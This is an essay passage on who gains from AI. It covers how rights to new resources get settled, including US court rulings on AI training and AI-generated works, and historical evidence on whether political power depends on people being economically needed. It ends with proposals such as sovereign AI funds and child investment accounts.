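Beraja and Yuchtman (2026), in *Growth at the Resource Frontier*, describe a pattern that long predates AI. Someone finds a use for a resource that nobody had thought valuable, so its legal ownership is unclear. The innovator takes it, and people with rival claims object. Courts or regulators then define the rights, often in the innovator's favor.

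Oil is the oldest of the four main cases. After Edwin Drake drilled the first well in Pennsylvania in 1859, prospectors pumped up oil that had been lying under their neighbors' land. Courts came to treat oil and gas like wild animals, which belong to whoever catches them. In 1889 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that once a neighbor's well draws off your gas, it is "no longer yours, but his".

In the early 1920s, thousands of radio stations took frequencies by broadcasting on them and drowned each other out. An Illinois court ruled in 1926 that the first user of a frequency had the right to it. The next year Congress set up a commission to allocate frequencies, and established stations got their licenses for free. In 2017 the government paid broadcasters about $10 billion to give some of the spectrum back.

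Google and Facebook recorded what people searched for and clicked on, and used the records to sell targeted advertising. Users sued, regulators fined Facebook $5 billion, and Europe gave people rights over their data, but both companies still collect it. Beraja and Yuchtman estimate that this data accounts for more than two-thirds of operating earnings in digital advertising. Their estimate is probably too high, because they attribute the whole extra price of targeted ads to the data and none to the software that interprets it.

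Online text is the fourth case, and the only one in which the main disputes are still open.

Innovators who take a resource without paying for it sometimes lose it later. Electric companies hung wires over New York's streets in the 1880s, and in 1889 a court let the city cut down thousands of feet of them. Other innovators pay from the start. DuPont could make plastics from refinery waste that had no market price, but oil companies clearly owned the waste, so DuPont had to buy it. In 1981 it bought the oil company Conoco for $7 billion.

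Beraja and Yuchtman chose famous cases, and a company that took something and quickly lost it in court would be less likely to become famous. Their history is good evidence that companies can profit from taking things, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### When taking pays better than buying

In their model, an innovator can buy a resource at its market value or take it and wait for trouble. The rightful claimant discovers the taking after 1/*δ* years on average. The innovator then wins the dispute with probability *θ*. A losing innovator gives up the resource and also pays a penalty of *ν* times its value. If *r* is the rate at which the innovator discounts future income, after allowing for growth in the resource's price, the expected gain from taking, as a fraction of what buying would cost, is

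$$R = 1 - \frac{\delta}{r+\delta}\,(1-\theta)(1+\nu)$$

The innovator takes the resource if *R* is above zero and otherwise makes a contract. In the formula for *R*, the 1 is the purchase price the innovator saves by not buying the resource. The rest is the expected cost of losing, which is smaller if claimants are slow to notice.

Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year and claimants need five years on average to discover that an innovator has taken a resource. An innovator with an even chance of winning the dispute profits on average from taking the resource unless the penalty for losing is more than twice the resource's value. With a 10% chance of winning, it still profits on average if the penalty is less than two-thirds of that value. If claimants noticed at once, that limit would fall to about a ninth. Delay matters this much because an innovator that loses keeps whatever it earned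 from the resource before the dispute.

Beraja and Yuchtman call the copying of online text a calculated gamble of this kind. In one standard version of their model, letting innovators keep everything they take maximizes welfare. They warn against applying this result to AI, because the model treats the resource as free to produce. That is true of radio waves, but people have to write books, and they may write less if they expect no payment. Full automation would weaken this objection because machines could write the new books, but people whose books developers had already used would still have a complaint.

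### What American courts have decided

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use to train a model on books and to scan printed books that Anthropic had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated books. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the model reproduced their text for users, so Alsup did not decide whether that would be legal.

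In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors presented too little evidence that its model hurt their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that both decisions depended on the facts before the judges, and neither binds other courts.

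The judges disagreed about how much a machine resembles a reader. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, because a single person can use a model to produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity it would otherwise take. Chhabria seems to be right about the economics, because although copyright has always let people learn from books for free, no reader could replace all the authors in a genre.

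Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million titles. The settlement received final approval in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). It sets no precedent and does not license future training. The penalty for piracy looks heavy next to the roughly $10 a book that Meta discussed paying for training text in 2023. But under Alsup's ruling, a developer can avoid this penalty by buying and scanning one copy of each book, and then owes the author nothing more.

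The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, a startup that has since closed. ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 practice questions and answers to train it, basing many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS used the contractor after failing to get a license, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

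On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because ROSS had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. The court did not decide whether training a generative model, which writes new text, is fair use, but lawyers expect to test the ruling's reasoning in the generative AI suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

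Thomson Reuters won because its headnotes had what Montgomery-Reeves called a "creative spark", not because its editors had worked hard. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that labor alone does not earn a copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea if there are only a few ways to express it. The objection has some force, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the judge's language. However, the trial judge counted only headnotes that differed clearly from the opinions they summarized.

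ROSS does not fit Beraja and Yuchtman's model well. In the basic model, an innovator should buy data when it has a clear owner and the innovator is unlikely to win in court, but this assumes that the owner will sell at a competitive price. An owner who sees the buyer as a rival may refuse to sell at any price.

The largest dispute, the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still open in a federal court in New York. The defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule for them without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief opposing this, arguing that developers now buy licenses for training data, so copying without one costs owners sales. If Stein accepts that argument, every license a developer signs to avoid a lawsuit will make its unlicensed copying harder to defend.

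### Work that no person made

Copyright disputes also arise over what AI models produce. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

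The appeals court found that the Copyright Act is written for human authors throughout. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, can pass to a surviving spouse and children, and requires a signature to transfer, none of which makes sense for a machine. Thaler also argued that he owned the picture as an employer owns what employees write, but the court answered that this rule, too, applies only to works with a human author. People usually own what their property produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf, but this does not give the owner of an AI system a copyright in its pictures.

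The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute. Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author because he built and used the system. The Copyright Office holds that prompts alone are usually not enough, but that people can own what they add, such as their edits or their arrangement of the material. This gives publishers a reason to exaggerate the human part, and an examiner can rarely tell from a finished novel who wrote it.

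### Who gains when nobody holds the copyright

The public gains from an uncopyrighted work only if people can get a copy. If a studio releases a film that a machine made, anyone may copy and sell it. But if a manufacturer's AI designs a better way to make batteries, the manufacturer can use the method in its own factory and tell nobody. Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential, whether a person or a machine produced it.

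Patents similarly require a human inventor. Thaler lost a case in 2022 over whether an AI system could be an inventor. Under today's rules, companies with fully automated production could not patent inventions that no person had conceived, so they would probably keep more inventions secret instead of publishing them, as a patent requires.

AI companies can also protect themselves by contract. Their terms commonly forbid customers from training competing models on what the AI writes, although some of the same companies defend their own right to train on other people's writing. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a stranger who finds the text online can generally use it. Contracts therefore protect text that customers publish less than copyright would.

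The public would therefore gain most from songs, films and articles, which are worth little to a seller who keeps them hidden. Whoever controls the model could still charge for a steady supply of new ones. Human artists would keep their copyrights but might have to compete with free work. The human authorship rule usefully prevents a company from claiming copyright in millions of machine-made songs, but it does not spread ownership of the models that make them.

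### Paying everyone whose work went in

Courts can award damages to copyright owners, but they have little to offer someone whose forum posts and product reviews were used to train a model along with everyone else's. Vipra (2025), in *AI automation is enclosure*, proposes a "data rent" that would pay everybody.

Vipra takes the idea from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine thought the earth was originally common property. He argued that farmers who improved a field deserved to own the improvement, but owed everyone else a ground rent because they had not made the land. Paine wanted to collect this rent through a 10% tax on inherited property and use it to pay every person a lump sum at 21 and a yearly amount from age 50.

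In Vipra's version, AI is enclosing people's capacity to earn a living from their intellect, as English landowners enclosed common fields. Developers would pay according to how much data they used in training, perhaps by the gigabyte, and the money would fund a basic income. Vipra notes that people displaced by enclosure could at least take factory jobs, and expects no equivalent this time.

The comparison with enclosing land fits data better than intellect. A villager could not graze a cow on a field after someone fenced it, but people can still think when a machine does the same work for less money. They lose the income their thinking used to earn, but workers have often lost income to competition without anyone owing them rent.

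The usual objection to paying for data is that one person's share is tiny and almost impossible to price. A model would work just as well without any particular person's posts. In the earlier wage formula, the developer's income is almost the same with or without that person, so there is nothing to bargain over. But contributors could bargain as a group, because there would be no model without everybody's text. The Comstock miners solved a milder form of this problem by forming unions.

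Vipra accepts that nobody can separate out one person's data and treats this as a reason to pay everyone equally. Equal payment would be crude as compensation for labor, since a novelist would get the same as someone who had never written a word. But it makes sense as ground rent, because Paine's payment was for a share in the commons and not for work. It could also continue after people had stopped producing anything useful for training machines, when royalties for new writing would end.

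The amount raised is a bigger difficulty. If a developer trained a model on 50 terabytes of text and paid $1,000 a gigabyte, this would raise $50 million, or about 15 cents for each American. Raising $1,000 for each American would require a rate of about $6.8 million a gigabyte, which would give developers a strong reason to use less human text. Vipra cites research showing that models get worse when they train on other models' output, but concedes that data would be a poor thing to tax if new methods needed less of it. A tax on profits would be harder to avoid by using less text, but it would lose the link to the people who wrote the text.

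Some writers have gained protection by bargaining. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, when studios still needed their scripts, and won a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it.

### Control that does not need a court

An owner who can physically stop others from using something may not need the law's help. In *Property Without Law*, Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues study this mainly in smart contracts, which are programs on a shared digital ledger that carry out an agreement automatically. A simpler example is the remote switch some American car lenders install so they can disable the car when a borrower misses a payment.

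Artists in the European Union have a legal right to a percentage of the price, starting at 4%, when someone resells their work. American artists have no such right, and a promise by the first buyer does not bind the next one. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art, got around this with a program that sent the artist a royalty at every resale, which in effect gave artists a new property right without legislation.

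It soon failed because buyers put the digital certificate for an artwork inside a new one and sold the new one on a site that charged no royalty. The program detected no sale of the original, so it collected nothing. OpenSea stopped collecting these royalties in February 2024. A newer system can block sales on such sites, but Bechtold and colleagues think it is too early to judge it.

They do not discuss AI models, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks its terms, whether or not anyone holds a copyright in the output. Once the customer has copied the output elsewhere, the company loses that control, as the artists did. Websites use similar methods against developers. Reddit and Twitter have restricted automated copying of their users' posts, which gives the sites something to sell but does not give users a share.

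Technical control would work much better on machines than on text, because a robot has to keep running to be useful. Jennifer called the police because her employees could operate the steel plant without her. If the plant's machines obeyed only her account, the employees could occupy the building and produce nothing. Bechtold and colleagues point out that a judge asked to enforce an ordinary property right can refuse, or award money instead, when enforcement would be harmful. A lock takes effect without a judge, so employees with a good claim to keep the plant open would have to go to court themselves and find someone who could start the machines.

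## Whether political power depends on being needed

Employees locked out of an automated factory would still have votes, and they could elect a government that ordered the owner to let them in. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse implies that such votes would lose their influence, because governments attend to people whose money and work they need. No country has automated all its production, so the evidence has to come from times when governments' need for people rose or fell. Researchers have mostly studied how poorer people got the vote, how oil states treat their citizens, and when governments tax the rich.

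### Why elites shared the vote

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000, which left about 23 million people without a vote. An act in 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and another in 1884 doubled it. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. It is puzzling that the people in power agreed to extend the vote, since they would pay much of the added tax.

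The best-known answer comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich minority governs, and in some years the poor majority can revolt. The rich can calm a revolt by handing out money, but once the danger passes they have no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves every year.

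Let *y* be a poor person's yearly income, *T* the most that taxing the rich could add to it, and *R* what the person would get each year after a revolution. In any given year there is a chance *q* that a revolt is possible, and people value next year's income at a fraction *β* of this year's. The rich have to concede the vote if

$$y + T\,[1-\beta(1-q)] \;<\; R \;<\; y+T$$

The left side is the steady income that would be worth as much as receiving money only in years of unrest, and the right side is a poor person's income in a democracy.

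Suppose average income is 100, a poor person earns 50, and taxes can take at most 60% of anyone's income. If the government shares the revenue equally, *T* is 30. Let *R* be 70 and *β* be 0.95. If a revolt is possible in one year out of five, occasional payments are worth only about 57, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 80. If a revolt is possible in four years out of five, the payments are worth 74 and the rich can keep power.

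People who can threaten the government most of the time may get money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under an oligarchy while Britain and France extended the vote. They later published a correction to the result (Acemoglu and Robinson 2018). Poor people may also accept money in one crisis if they expect to win the vote in the next, which lets the rich delay extending it. This matters mainly when *q*, how often the poor can threaten the government, is close to the threshold, which is about 65% in the example.

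In this model, the poor have power because they could take over the economy and leave the rich with nothing, not because anyone needs their work. Work may have helped indirectly by bringing people together in cities, where they could organize. But even if the theory is correct, it is evidence that political voice depends on being dangerous rather than useful.

### What automation would do to the bargain

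The paper does not discuss automation, but its terms can be used to work through the consequences.

Full automation would probably change *R* the most. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution always succeeds. If robot police cut its chance of success to 70%, and failed rebels got nothing, *R* would fall from 70 to 49 in the example. Poor people would then do better to keep their 50, so the rich would not have to offer them anything. Factories that ran only on their owners' orders would lower *R* further.

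Automation would also lower a poor person's income, *y*, leaving the poor with less to lose by revolting. If *y* fell to 20 while average income stayed at 100, the rich could refuse all concessions only if a revolt had less than about a 29% chance of success. If that chance were 70%, they would still have to extend the vote. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the chance of a successful revolt fell faster than poor people's incomes.

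Surveillance might make unrest rarer, which lowers *q*. In the model, a lower *q* makes promises of money less believable, so people have more reason to demand the vote when a crisis occurs. If people expected each crisis to be weaker than the last, they would have good reason to insist on lasting rights early, and the rich would have equally good reason to stall.

For people who can already vote, the most important assumption is that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson defend it by arguing that people are difficult to exclude once they have formed parties. Their own account of France includes an exception. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the next year. If excluding people is difficult partly because they strike or riot, automation would make it easier.

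Trammell and Patel cite Garfinkel (2021) for the view that ordinary people would lose political power after losing their economic power. Garfinkel also argues that industrial owners had less to fear from democracy than landlords did, because factories are harder to divide up than estates and the schools that voters wanted also trained the owners' workers. But in an automated economy, redistribution would be simple and would not benefit the owners. Garfinkel adds that democracy has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries in which states have existed. However, most of that history is of farming societies, so it is a guide to an automated society only if the two are similar in relevant ways.

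Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about countries that are already rich and democratic. AI may destabilize politics by widening the gap between most workers and those who own capital or are highly skilled, but economic growth and elected governments' ability to respond may reduce the damage. This argument concerns a world where some labor is still valuable. Under full automation, governments would have more to distribute, but if Garfinkel is right, they would have less reason to distribute it.

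### How well the threat of revolution explains the vote

Reform tended to follow unrest. Farm workers rioted across England in 1830, two years before the first Reform Act, and a crowd rioted in London's Hyde Park the year before the second. Germany became a full democracy in 1919 after its army collapsed and revolution threatened. Swedish conservatives stopped resisting reform in 1918, amid an economic crisis at home and revolutions in Russia and Germany.

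Acemoglu and Robinson quote the British prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying that the principle of his 1832 reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and points out errors in how they present the evidence. This weakens the evidence from Britain but not from Germany or Sweden.

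Historians have also explained the reforms by competition between parties. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a more radical bill than the Liberal one they had just defeated, perhaps hoping the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and that the party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to control its details. That is plausible, although politicians sometimes misjudge what will win them votes.

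Changing values are harder to dismiss as an explanation for democratization. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that ideas cannot explain the timing, because those of Rousseau and Paine had spread through Europe long before Germany or Sweden democratized. But they accept that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes changed, since the suffragettes never seriously threatened revolution. They consider this a special case because women's votes had little effect on redistribution between rich and poor, but the exception covers about half the adult population. They also describe the American evidence as more mixed and leave it out of the paper.

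Revolutions abroad offer a somewhat cleaner test, because they can frighten a government that has faced no uprising of its own. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. But news of a revolution can also spread its ideas, so fear may not be the only reason for such reforms.

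### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine's comparison with rentier states depends on the empirical claim that governments become less accountable when their money does not come from their people. Ross (2001) tested this claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross compared each country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports relative to GDP five years earlier, controlling for income, religion, and the country's previous democracy score.

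A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the idea that being needed matters, because farming employs far more people for each dollar of exports and sends less of the money directly to the state. Oil also did more harm in poor countries. A discovery worth $10 billion a year predicted a loss of 0.93 points in a country with an average income of $800, compared with 0.16 points in one with an average income of $8,000.

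Part of the pattern reflects where the oil is. When Ross allowed for the general lack of democracy on the Arabian Peninsula and in sub-Saharan Africa, the effect of oil shrank by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. A more serious problem, reported in a footnote, is that the effect was no longer significant when Ross compared each country only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries.

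Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centered a 2011 study on that comparison, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no evidence that oil or minerals hold back democracy. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on such resources might have suffered politically.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the effect had appeared only recently. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries contain almost no relevant cases. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at nearly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. The difference remained when they compared each country with itself over time.

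Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms. The countries already had the oil, and the industry already employed few people, but now the money went to the state. Ross was defending a theory he had helped to establish, but Lall independently reached the same conclusion after correcting for missing data.

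If that explanation is right, the political effect of automation might depend on who received the profits. AI companies that paid little tax would leave a government dependent on its remaining workers, as foreign oil companies once did. A government that owned the machines, or taxed them heavily, could afford to help everyone, but it would depend less on its citizens, as oil states have since the 1970s.

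The most informative evidence comes from countries whose oil production has declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries from ten years before their production peaked to 20 years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 percentage points higher than that trend would predict, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic than before.

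Government revenue began to fall a year after oil production peaked, and protests and electoral competition increased. Geology, prices and policy all affect when production peaks, so something else could have caused both the decline and the political change, but Andersen and colleagues consider this unlikely. The reason losing oil money has this effect is less clear. A government that needs taxes may have to listen to taxpayers, or a government without oil money may be too poor to buy support and pay its soldiers. Only the first explanation involves people being needed. Ross quotes a critic who says there has been "no translation of tax burden into pressures for democratization" in the Middle East.

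Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports no consensus on whether the political resource curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that having a lot of oil makes authoritarian governments more stable. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that Guyana's oil boom has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts. But the boom is recent, and the effects that Andersen and colleagues measured took over a decade to develop.

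### What Norway can and cannot show

Norway earns a lot from oil and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* attributes this mainly to Norway having been a full democracy long before it found oil. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, also credit good institutions and the technical difficulty of drilling offshore, which encouraged Norwegians to develop new skills instead of fighting over the proceeds.

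Assets abroad now finance a growing share of Norway's budget, according to its government, and elections there have continued as before. This is evidence against the idea that a government stops listening to its citizens as soon as it has another source of income.

But Norway has never stopped needing its people to work. Fuel exports were 13% of its GDP in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. The Norwegian government aims to raise the share of people aged 20 to 64 who have jobs from 80.5% to 83% by 2035 (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *Long-term Perspectives on the Norwegian Economy 2024*, 2024). If it neglected schools or provoked a general strike, it would quickly suffer the consequences. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from work, but the country has not experienced the loss of work itself.

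### Conscription and taxes on the rich

War provides a different test, because a state fighting for survival suddenly needs nearly everyone. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. The steepest increases in taxes on the rich came with the two world wars, and they were larger in countries that raised mass armies. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Neither high inequality nor giving more people the vote reliably led to high taxes on the rich.

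Wars are expensive, so some increase was likely regardless of who fought. Comparing countries that did and did not mobilize can only partly separate the effect of conscription from the effect of paying for a long war.

Scheve and Stasavage explain the taxes by fairness. The state was forcing ordinary men to risk their lives while some owners profited from the war, so people accepted that the rich should give up something too. On this explanation, soldiers gained because their sacrifice deserved compensation, without having to threaten anyone. A robot army would remove that argument along with the soldiers' leverage. People could still have other reasons to think the state had unfairly favored the rich, such as government contracts or subsidies for AI companies.

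Votes alone may not be enough to bring about heavy taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson show that taxes and schooling expanded after Britain extended the vote, and nearly all ten-year-olds there were in school by 1900, up from 40% in 1870. But if Scheve and Stasavage are right, voters did not impose very high tax rates on the rich until a war gave them a reason to.

### Whether votes alone protect pensioners

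Pensioners look like the best evidence that people can keep an income when employers no longer want them. They rarely strike and nobody drafts them, yet they receive some of the largest transfers in every rich country. But they do vote, usually at higher rates than the young.

American politicians have been careful with pensioners. When Congress raised the age for full Social Security benefits from 65 to 67 in 1983, it phased in the change over decades, so that it fell on people who were still working. Greek pensioners could vote too, but their governments cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 under pressure from foreign lenders. Pensioners' votes gave them influence over Greek politicians, but by then those politicians did not control the money.

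It is hard to tell how much of pensioners' protection comes from their votes. Workers may also favor pensions because they expect to grow old themselves and might otherwise have to support their own parents. Many people also think pensioners have earned their pensions. Children cannot vote, yet governments spend heavily on their education, partly because their parents vote and partly because the children will work later. Bismarck's Germany provided pensions when its parliament could not appoint ministers.

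In a fully automated economy, people without work would lack some of these advantages, and after a generation nobody could point to a career of contributions. But pensioners are a minority who need allies, while people without much capital would be a large majority. They could easily outvote the owners, as long as the owners and the army accepted the result. Indonesia's independent miners, whose demonstrations officials wanted to avoid, had some of this kind of power.

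### Power through disruption

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of work, because power can come from "being sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. Machines might take over all the jobs and still leave many people able to cause serious harm. They compare widely shared power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When people stopped doing physical jobs, they went to the gym to stay fit, and a society could similarly find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared.

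Their example is a worker who threatens to release an engineered virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They do not recommend this, but hope people could have enough power to demand a say in the laws without having enough to devastate the world.

It may be very hard to give people one without the other. A strike needs thousands of people to agree, costs the strikers their pay, and ends when they go back to work, whereas one person can release a virus and nobody can call it off. That power would go to the most reckless people, while votes and strikes favor the largest group. Governments would also have a strong reason to watch everyone closely and keep dangerous tools away from the public, which could leave ordinary people weaker than before.

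A threat to release a virus is also less credible than a threat of revolution. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich fear a revolution because the poor would gain from it. Someone who released a virus would gain nothing and might die, so the threat is believable mainly from people with little to lose.

Reversible disruption would be safer. Trammell and Ho suggest that citizens might own machines with off switches, so they could shut them down much as strikers withhold their labor. Sit-ins and blockades can have a similar effect without new technology, but they work only if the authorities are reluctant to hurt participants.

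### Bargaining before the machines arrive

Workers who can still stop production do not have to rely on any of this. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days and closed ports from Maine to Texas. They returned after employers offered to raise pay by about 62% over six years, and the two sides then negotiated over automation. The contract that union members ratified in February 2025 bars fully automated equipment and allows partly automated machinery only under rules that protect jobs.

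Most unions bargain over *w*, the wage in the earlier formula. The dockworkers were also able to bargain over *b*, what the ports could earn without them, because *b* was still very low. A port cannot move its cargo to another country to escape a strike, and dockworkers at most of the competing ports belonged to the same union. Few other workers have such a strong position. An office worker whose employer can quickly buy software to do the same work has much less time to negotiate.

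Such a contract can delay automation, but it doesn't remove the incentive to automate. Shippers may send more goods through ports elsewhere, and the owners will want more freedom to automate when they next negotiate. The contract expires in September 2030, when the union's bargaining power will depend on how many of the ports' machines still need human operators.

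## Proposals to spread income from machines and control over them

The dockworkers won limits on their employers' machines but no share in owning them. Most proposals for a fully automated economy would instead let owners automate as much as they like and give everyone else part of the proceeds. Trammell and Ho rank these proposals by how much control they give people over capital. A basic income gives the least, a state-owned fund gives more, and shares in people's own names usually give more still. People would have the most control if they owned machines that they could switch off.

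### Cash and public services

Under a universal basic income, the government taxes the owners of capital and pays everyone cash. People can influence the owners only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. If politicians stopped caring about voters, or could no longer collect the tax, people without savings would have no other means of support.

A government could instead provide everything people need for free, including food and housing, which most people in Norway and Sweden have to buy. Trammell and Ho describe such services but don't place them on their scale. The services probably belong below cash, because nobody can save a hospital visit or use it to buy shares. A government that owned everyone's home could also threaten to evict its critics.

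Trammell and Ho suggest three reasons for a government to hand out capital rather than cash that people could use to buy it. People used to living on wages might save too little, one large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and widely held capital protects everyone from domination by a few rich people. The last reason seems the most important. Few people would pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their neighbors, so most would buy too little capital if given cash.

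### Funds that the state owns

A sovereign wealth fund holds shares and other assets for the public. The state can then influence companies through shareholder votes as well as laws, and it still receives dividends if a company relocates.

Alaska built its fund from oil royalties. The fund holds over $89 billion and paid every Alaskan a $1,000 dividend in 2025, according to the sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the US Senate. Five percent of the fund would come to about $6,000 for each resident, but most of what the state withdraws goes into its budget. Alaskans have little legal protection against further cuts to the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators had to approve the dividend like any other spending.

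Norway's fund, which invests only abroad, was worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or over $10,000 a person, on public services instead of sending out checks. In both places, citizens control the fund only through elections.

The Senate bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would create a fund of this kind from shares in AI companies. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would have to give the fund half its shares. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and pay out 5% of it each year. The sponsors expect the fund to be worth $7 trillion at first, and at that value the annual payout would be a little over $1,000 per American.

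The fund would start with shares, not cash, so if the companies paid no dividends, it would presumably have to sell about 5% of its shares every year. At that rate, half of its original stake would be gone in 14 years. If AI stocks fell, the fund's payments would shrink, and because it would own half of each company, it would lose as much as all the other shareholders together. The sponsors say that the companies, not the government, would bear these losses, but that is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares.

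The bill had not passed by late August, and companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). President Trump has also discussed public stakes with AI companies, but had released no details by July.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a much smaller offer, proposing to put 5% of the company into a national fund, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports a valuation of $850 billion, which would make the stake worth $42.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would receive about $6 annually.

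Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. The size of OpenAI's offer makes this plausible. Although six dollars would not change anyone's life, owning $42.5 billion in shares would give the government a reason to want OpenAI's share price to rise.

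Governments have so far bought stakes in technology companies mostly for industrial policy. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the United States invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI startups in 2026, but neither this fund nor the Intel investment pays citizens a dividend.

### Shares that citizens own

Universal basic capital would give each person income-earning assets. To stop the income, a government would have to confiscate property, which is usually harder than cutting a budget.

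A 2025 US tax law created Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children that resemble universal basic capital on a small scale, though this comparison is an inference. The Treasury has opened an account for every eligible child and adds $1,000 for those born from 2025 to 2028. Deposits passed $9 billion in November, including over $1 billion from friends and family, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). SpaceX has pledged one share to every active account, and Elon Musk has promised to match it, according to Sinkewicz's *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* (2026).

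There are about 70 million Trump Accounts, but Cirrone (2026) notes in *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children* that parents have to claim them before a child can benefit. Nine billion dollars divided among all the accounts is about $130 each. If the government's $1,000 grew by 7% a year, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18, and 5% of that is $170 a year. For now, a year's income from an account wouldn't replace a month's wages, but the accounts could become a way to distribute much larger sums.

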